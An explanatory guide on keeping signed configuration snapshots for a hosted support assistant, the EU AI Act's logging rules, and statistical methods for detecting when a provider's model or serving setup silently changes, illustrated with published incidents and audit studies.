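In March, a customer complains that on 5 January the support assistant promised a refund 60 days after purchase. The company's limit is 30 days.

The team finds the answer in its log, with the snapshot digest `a91c44...`. The team verifies that snapshot and compares it with the previous one, from 14:00. Only the digest of the system prompt differs. The saved prompts show that a new release at 14:10 dropped the sentence about the 30-day limit. The quality tests didn't include a question about refunds, so the release passed. At 14:31 the team noticed a different problem with the prompt and restored the old prompt.

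The team found a 21-minute configuration change because deployments trigger a snapshot in addition to the hourly ones. The hourly snapshots at 14:00 and 15:00 have the same configuration digest, so with those alone, the team would have told the auditor that nothing changed that afternoon. A change that short had only a 35% chance of appearing in an hourly snapshot.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
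|---|---|---|
| Which model did the team request? | Claude Fable 5 | Snapshot |
| Which model did the service report for this answer? | Claude Fable 5 | Saved response |
| What had changed? | The system prompt, from 14:10 to 14:31 | Deployment snapshots and saved prompts |
| Who changed it? | The author of the commit | Code repository, not the snapshot |
| Did the team write the record after the complaint? | No | Timestamp |
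| Which other customers may have had wrong answers? | Those whose log entries have the same digest | Application log |
| Did Anthropic run the weights of Fable 5? | Unknown | None |
| Would the old prompt have prevented the mistake? | Probably, but the team has to test it | None |

The second-to-last question matters less here because the missing sentence is a sufficient explanation. If no setting had changed, that question would have been the main one, and nobody could have answered it from the snapshot.

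### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Customer support assistants usually aren't high-risk.

The Act also uses the word "provider" differently from most engineers. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider of a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority. A team that builds a hiring tool on Anthropic's API and sells it is therefore the provider of that tool, even though Anthropic provides the model.

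*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't mention model identifiers, digests or signatures. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results.

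Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so a deployer doesn't have to produce records that exist only inside Anthropic. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

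The EU postponed all three articles in July 2026 without changing their wording. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Older copies, such as the version of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still show 2 August 2026. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Replacing the hosted model behind a hiring tool could count as a significant design change, and dated snapshots would show when the model was replaced.

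The same law also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A team could use this agreement to ask for notice of model changes. The law also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to keep data and documents, which would override a plan to delete them after six months.

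Technical standards for these logs are not yet final. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart went out for comment on 28 May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). A team that designs its log format now should expect to adjust it.

### What government guidance recommends

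NIST and several security agencies give broader advice, which is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024), on secure development of generative AI, recommends that developers provide digests or signatures for their models and track where the components came from. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, fits the example team's situation more closely. It advises organisations to keep models, parameters and configurations under version control and to archive a hashed copy of each release in a tamper-proof place.

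| Text | Who it concerns | What to keep | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Law from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Those logs, for at least six months | Law from the same dates |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Developers of AI models and systems | Digests or signatures, and provenance | Advice |
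| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Organisations that run AI systems | Versioned configurations and archived releases | Advice |

None of these texts requires a signed configuration snapshot, but a team with a high-risk system still has good reason to keep one. A log entry with the model name `support-chat` may satisfy the retention rule without letting anyone work out which model that was.

Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. If the team deleted its records on 5 July, it would have had them for the complaint in March but not for a lawsuit the following year. The team should lock its stored records for as long as customers can bring a claim, and never for less than the legal minimum.

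## Testing whether a hosted model has changed under the same name

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. A customer's configuration snapshots from before and during the faults would probably have shown identical settings. A team has to test the model's answers to notice this kind of change.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

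Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong:

| Fault | Cause | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September |
| Wrong characters | A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
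| Lost words | New code triggered a compiler bug, and servers sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was much lower on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

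Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its quality tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load change. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status page entry *Model output quality* (2025).

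### Cases from 2026

In spring 2026, users again reported worse answers from Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
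- On 16 April, Anthropic added a limit on answer length to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong with the models behind Claude Code. The example team should therefore send its test prompts through its own support program, with the same system prompt and settings that customers get. It can also send a second set straight to the API. If only the answers to the first set get worse, the cause is probably in the team's program.

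On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident for one of its models, titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which affected three parts of its API. In its first notice, OpenAI did not give the cause or the share of requests affected. A customer with test results from that morning and the day before could have compared them to check whether the problem affected its own service.

### The tests and the access they need

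| Test | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answers to a fixed set of prompts | Text | Misses small or rare changes |
| Compare many answers to the same prompts with an earlier sample | Text | Needs many calls |
| Repeat prompts on which two words are nearly tied | Text, at temperature 0 | The prompts look like tests |
| Track the probabilities of the first word | A provider that returns them | Most services don't |
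| Compare with a reference copy | The model's weights | Works only for open-weight models |

The example team can use only the first two for its hosted model. The API version the team calls no longer accepts a temperature setting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the providers that returned no token probabilities in March 2025.

### Scoring a fixed set of prompts

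The team can collect support questions with answers it can check, such as the number of days a customer has to return a product, and record the share the model gets right. The number of prompts it needs in each of two samples is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall, at 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 prompts. Smaller falls need far more:

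| Fall in correct answers | Prompts in each sample |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

A fault that affects few requests is even harder to find this way. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 60% on a misconfigured server. If 16% of requests are misrouted, as in the worst hour at Anthropic, the overall score falls to 85.2%, and the team needs about 740 prompts per sample to detect the drop. If 0.8% are misrouted, the score falls by only a quarter of a point, and the team needs about 250,000 prompts per sample.

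Using the same prompts each time and comparing the results prompt by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed. If 7% of the prompts change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right, accuracy still falls five points, but about 280 prompts are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot from one run to the next.

The choice of questions can matter as much as their number. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found a service sold as GPT-4o mini that behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two models score 44.61% and 42.93%, so a customer who used only that benchmark might not have noticed the difference. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they score 14.44% and 3.33%.

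If another model grades the answers, the team has to pin its version too, because a stricter grader lowers scores just as a worse model would. The safest method is to save the old answers and grade them together with the new ones, in random order and without dates. This also helps when a complaint arrives before the team has set up any tests. In March, for example, the team can take January's questions from its log, resend them with January's system prompt, and have the old and new answers graded together, but only if the provider still offers the model.

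### How often a test gives a false alarm

A test at the 5% level that runs every day gives a false alarm about once every 20 days. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Engineers who investigate an imaginary fault every three weeks will start ignoring the alarms. The team can use a stricter level, at the cost of more prompts:

| Significance level | Prompts per sample for a fall from 90% to 85% | Average time between false alarms, testing daily |
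|---|---|---|
| 5% | 680 | 20 days |
| 1% | 1,020 | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 1,490 | 1,000 days |

Testing several things at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing more often does. If the team scores ten categories of question separately, each at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

These figures assume a fresh baseline for every comparison, but most teams would collect one baseline and keep it. Suppose the true score is 90% and the team measures 92% on its first 680 prompts. Later samples will usually score lower than that, and the test will give a false alarm on about one day in six. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because the repeat uses the same inflated baseline. The team should collect several thousand baseline answers, spread over a week or more, before it relies on the test.

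Auditors who test a model repeatedly can also use a confidence sequence, which is a range for an unknown value that stays valid however often they check it. *SLICE* (2026) applies this method to an API that secretly answers some share of its queries with a cheaper model. The auditor asks for random output, because language models are poor random number generators and each has its own reproducible biases. In the experiment, the two models' replies overlapped so little that a single reply was strong evidence of which one had answered. The experiment used real replies but simulated the rerouting, and two similar versions of one model might be much harder to separate.

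### Sticky routing

Anthropic's routing was sticky, so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. A few users therefore got many bad answers while most got none.

Sticky routing also makes a large test less useful if the prompts come from only a few accounts. Suppose a provider assigns each account to a server and the team tests from five accounts. If 16% of accounts are on bad servers, there is a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that all five are on good ones, and the team could send a million prompts without finding the problem. If 0.8% of accounts are on bad servers, that chance rises to 96%. For a 95% chance of including at least one account on a bad server, the team would need 18 accounts in the first case and 373 in the second.

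Anthropic doesn't say whether its routing depended on the account, the conversation or something else. The team should start a new conversation for each test prompt, in case every message in a conversation is routed the same way, and spread the prompts over the day.

It can also run simple checks on every answer it gives customers, which cover far more conversations than any test. A script that looks for Thai or Chinese characters in English answers would have caught the second fault of 2025. Similar scripts can track refusals, answer length and cut-off answers.

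### Comparing output distributions

A model's answers can change without becoming more or less correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the distribution of a service's answers with that of a trusted source, which can be the published weights or the same API at an earlier date.

The test asks for several answers to each prompt and counts how many positions in two answers contain the same character or word piece. It then calculates:

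distance = average match within sample A + average match within sample B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose two answers from the old sample match in 12 places on average, and so do two from the new sample, but an old and a new answer match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the program shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the test reports a difference.

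The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarks, using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that served Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

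Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the quantized version for only some answers. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would an honest one.

### Near ties and token probabilities

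At temperature 0, a model should always choose its most likely next word, so most prompts produce the same first word every time. On a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one appears. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use these prompts to detect changes to a model, because even a small change tends to break the tie, after which the same word appears every time.

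They find the prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. For monitoring, they use five such prompts, each with 50 reference answers and three new answers a day. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence because, if two words are equally likely, all three answers agree a quarter of the time by chance. The chance of this on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

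Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, where the company recorded that it had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per year for each endpoint in the study, most of which were cheap.

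Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the most likely next words. These contain more information than the chosen word, but they fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in varying groups and on different machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" repeatedly, averages the log-probability of each possible first word, and checks whether the averages have changed. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

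The researchers monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months, using a much stricter threshold. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of these changes. The method also works on few services, because it needs log-probabilities and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

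### Comparing a vendor with a reference copy

The example team has a verified copy of its 70-billion-parameter model. If it rents extra capacity from a vendor that offers the same model, it can compare the vendor's answers with those from its own copy, but checking for an exact match doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling switched off, and no service's answers exactly matched those of a local copy.

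*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the vendor. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt locally, scores them all along with the vendor's, and notes where the vendor's answer ranks. If both sides run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so vendor answers that keep ranking near one end suggest that something differs between the two sides.

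The difference may be harmless. Honest vendors choose their own temperature, add system prompts and discourage repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these choices from secret substitution:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each of the vendor's answers is to it. The score is the difference from the expected surprise, in standard deviations.
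2. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores average roughly zero. This removes most shifts that affect all answers together.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, the vendor fails.

At 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the test gave false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a vendor answered 10% of requests with another model, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adapted and calibrated for the same range of honest configurations, never detected it in the main comparison. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

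However, the new test never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model from the developer's own platform and requests used default settings. It usually detected the same release from another provider. The test also needs a correct list of legitimate configurations. The developer's own endpoint applies a setting that discourages repeated words, and it passed only because the list included such settings.

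A customer can check a reseller of a closed model by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the official API. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test endpoints with questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its wrong answers can be as repeatable as its right ones. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Once the reference answers exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a fingerprint test. These figures don't apply to the example team's hosted model, because the team calls Anthropic directly. It has no outside reference, so it can only compare Anthropic's current answers with earlier ones.

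### How Moonshot checks vendors of Kimi K2

A developer that publishes its weights has a reason to check vendors, since users may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test of tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use other programs.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version with 2,000 prompts, half of Moonshot's set. It sends them to the vendor and compares the results with saved answers from Moonshot's API. One score measures whether the vendor's model calls a tool on the same prompts:

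similarity = 2 × prompts where both call a tool ÷ (vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls)

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the similarity between a vendor's decisions to call a tool and those of Moonshot's own service, as well as the share of the vendor's calls that have the right format. Results from 15 November 2025 show why both measures are necessary. All 1,703 of Fireworks' tool calls had the right format, but Moonshot's own service made 1,958 calls. Even if Moonshot's model also called a tool on every prompt where Fireworks did, the similarity can't exceed 93%. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The table gives the similarity of Moonshot's own Turbo service only as "at least 73%".

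Moonshot has since added other tests. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a set of competition mathematics problems makes the model write long answers, which reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot also gives vendors access to models before release, so they can find problems in their own systems before users do, and plans a public leaderboard.

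A vendor can fail a test even when its copy of the weights is correct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Compatibility depended on the version of the chat template, and Moonshot's updated templates worked best. Template problems are easier to fix than most because anyone with the model's files can compare the templates.

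### Why a test rarely identifies the cause

Most of these tests measure only how much two sets of answers differ, and several causes can produce the same difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers that offered the same model. The test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level programs that run the calculations. A flag is therefore not proof that a provider swapped the model.

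Other evidence can narrow the possibilities:

| Possible cause | Clue | Why the clue is weak |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Answers change on many subjects and stay changed | A new system prompt can do the same |
| Quantization | Small changes everywhere, often larger in long answers | A software bug can do the same |
| Serving software | The change affects one region or platform, or comes and goes | Providers may also release new weights region by region |
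| Hidden system prompt | Tone or length changes; the same prompt uses more input tokens | The provider may not count its own instructions |
| Filter | Refusals rise on certain subjects | The model itself may have become more cautious |
| Reasoning effort | The model uses fewer reasoning tokens and answers faster | A faster server also answers faster |
| Ordinary randomness | The difference disappears in a fresh sample | So does a temporary fault |

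Reasoning effort is the newest addition to this list. A customer who pays for high effort could get the right model with too little thinking. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that existing tests of model identity can't audit reasoning effort, and proposes a way to do so.

### How a provider could treat tests differently

A dishonest provider could pass a test by recognising it. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then sends the matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. The provider could do the same with questions such as "What model are you?", or instruct the cheaper model to give the expected name. The cheapest tests, such as repeated prompts and random inputs that ask for a single word, are among the easiest to recognise and evade.

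A provider can also make a test impossible without cheating on it. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had started to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers called them through OpenRouter. This ruled out the requests for one word of output that their log-probability test relied on, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them. OpenAI may well have had reasons unrelated to such tests.

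There is no evidence that Anthropic treats test traffic differently, and it states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. A team can still make its tests hard to recognise with little effort. It should use the same account and program as its real traffic, write prompts that resemble customers' questions, send them at irregular times and replace some of them every month. It should also keep a few unsent prompts in reserve. If the model scores well on the regular prompts after a suspected change but badly on the reserve ones, the provider may have recognised the regular prompts, or the reserve ones may just be harder. To tell which, the team needs scores from before the change on similar prompts that were new at the time.

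Testing a model's answers would not stop a provider from using another model for a small random share of requests. Hardware attestation that covers the weights avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on those answers.

### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the example team's score for its hosted model falls from 90% to 84% on a Tuesday.

1. **Save the outputs.** The team keeps every prompt, full response, request ID and time, including the answers that were correct. It signs and timestamps the file in the same way as a snapshot, because the fault may disappear within hours.
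2. **Repeat the test.** It sends the prompts again in new conversations and adds some new ones. If the score returns to 90%, the alarm may have been chance or a short fault, so the team repeats the test later that day and the next morning.
3. **Compare snapshots.** If the configuration digest has changed since the last good test, the team restores the old settings in a test environment and runs the prompts there. It also checks the responses for a different reported model or a fallback, and reads the provider's status page and release notes.
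4. **Query another region or platform.** Anthropic's own API offers only `us` and `global`, so Bedrock is a better comparison. On 31 August 2025, a large enough test on both would have found many more bad answers on Anthropic's API, which would have suggested a serving fault there. If both get worse together, a change to the model itself is more likely.
5. **Ask the provider.** The team sends a few request IDs, the times, the regions and the two scores, with examples of the same question answered well before and badly now. It asks whether the weights, the serving software, the system prompt or a filter changed.

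The team should protect its customers while it waits for the reply. It can switch to another pinned model that has passed the same tests or have staff review answers on the subjects that got worse.

A provider may not explain a suspected change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about such changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Anthropic was more forthcoming about its own faults, and says users' reports of specific changes and examples helped it isolate those faults.
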